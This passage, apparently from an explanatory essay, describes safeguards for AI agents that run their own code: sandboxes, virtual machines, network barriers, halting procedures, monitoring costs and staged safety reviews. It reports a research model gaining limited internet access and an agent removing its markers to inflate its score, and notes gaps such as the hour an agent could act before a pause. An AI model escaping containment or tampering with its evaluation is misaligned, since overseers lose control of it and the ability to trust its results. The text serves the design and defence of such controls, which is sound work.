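Every evolution framework runs code that no person has read. The risk is modest when the code solves a circle-packing problem, but greater when a capable agent can run commands, install software and change its own scaffold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and little network access. They kept every version of the code so they could trace and undo changes, and did not use the evolved agents for real work. They found no harmful behaviour, but warn that larger versions of the experiment could be unsafe.

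From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a more detailed account of the safeguards the company now uses to contain its strongest models. The case concerns general research models, not an evolution framework, but the same safeguards suit any agent that runs its own code.

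Isolation has several layers. A sandbox limits what the model's code may do, and a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates that code from the physical computer. A network barrier cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet, so a fault in one sandbox is not enough to let a model escape. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break through, which tests the barriers against the abilities they have to contain, though a failed attempt doesn't prove that escape is impossible.

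Cutting off the internet hinders research agents, which often need software packages, documentation and data. Developers can copy approved material into the isolated network in advance, but the agent can't look up anything they didn't expect it to need.

If isolation fails, someone has to notice and stop the work. OpenAI can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, but detecting the problem and deciding what to do can take much longer. Under the rules that Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described in August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert was serious, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was false. An agent could try a great many commands in an hour. Automatic stops avoid this delay for clear violations.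 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the system halts the work itself if monitoring finds that a model in training has reached the internet.

In August OpenAI estimated that such monitoring added 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. A company that competes on speed has a reason to cut this expense, which is one argument for requiring such safeguards by law.

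OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that frontier reinforcement learning should not continue without structured safety documents. An evolution framework could have similar stages, with engineers reviewing an evolved scaffold before it runs other searches and again before it gets access to company code or the internet.

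Isolation protects computers outside the experiment but doesn't protect the score, since the agent that removed its markers could do so without leaving its sandbox. To prevent this, the sandbox could record every command where the agent can't edit the record, and the evaluator could compare that record with the agent's account. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest a broader safeguard: keeping one part of the system that agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. As later systems let agents edit more of the search procedure, developers will have to decide which parts must stay fixed.
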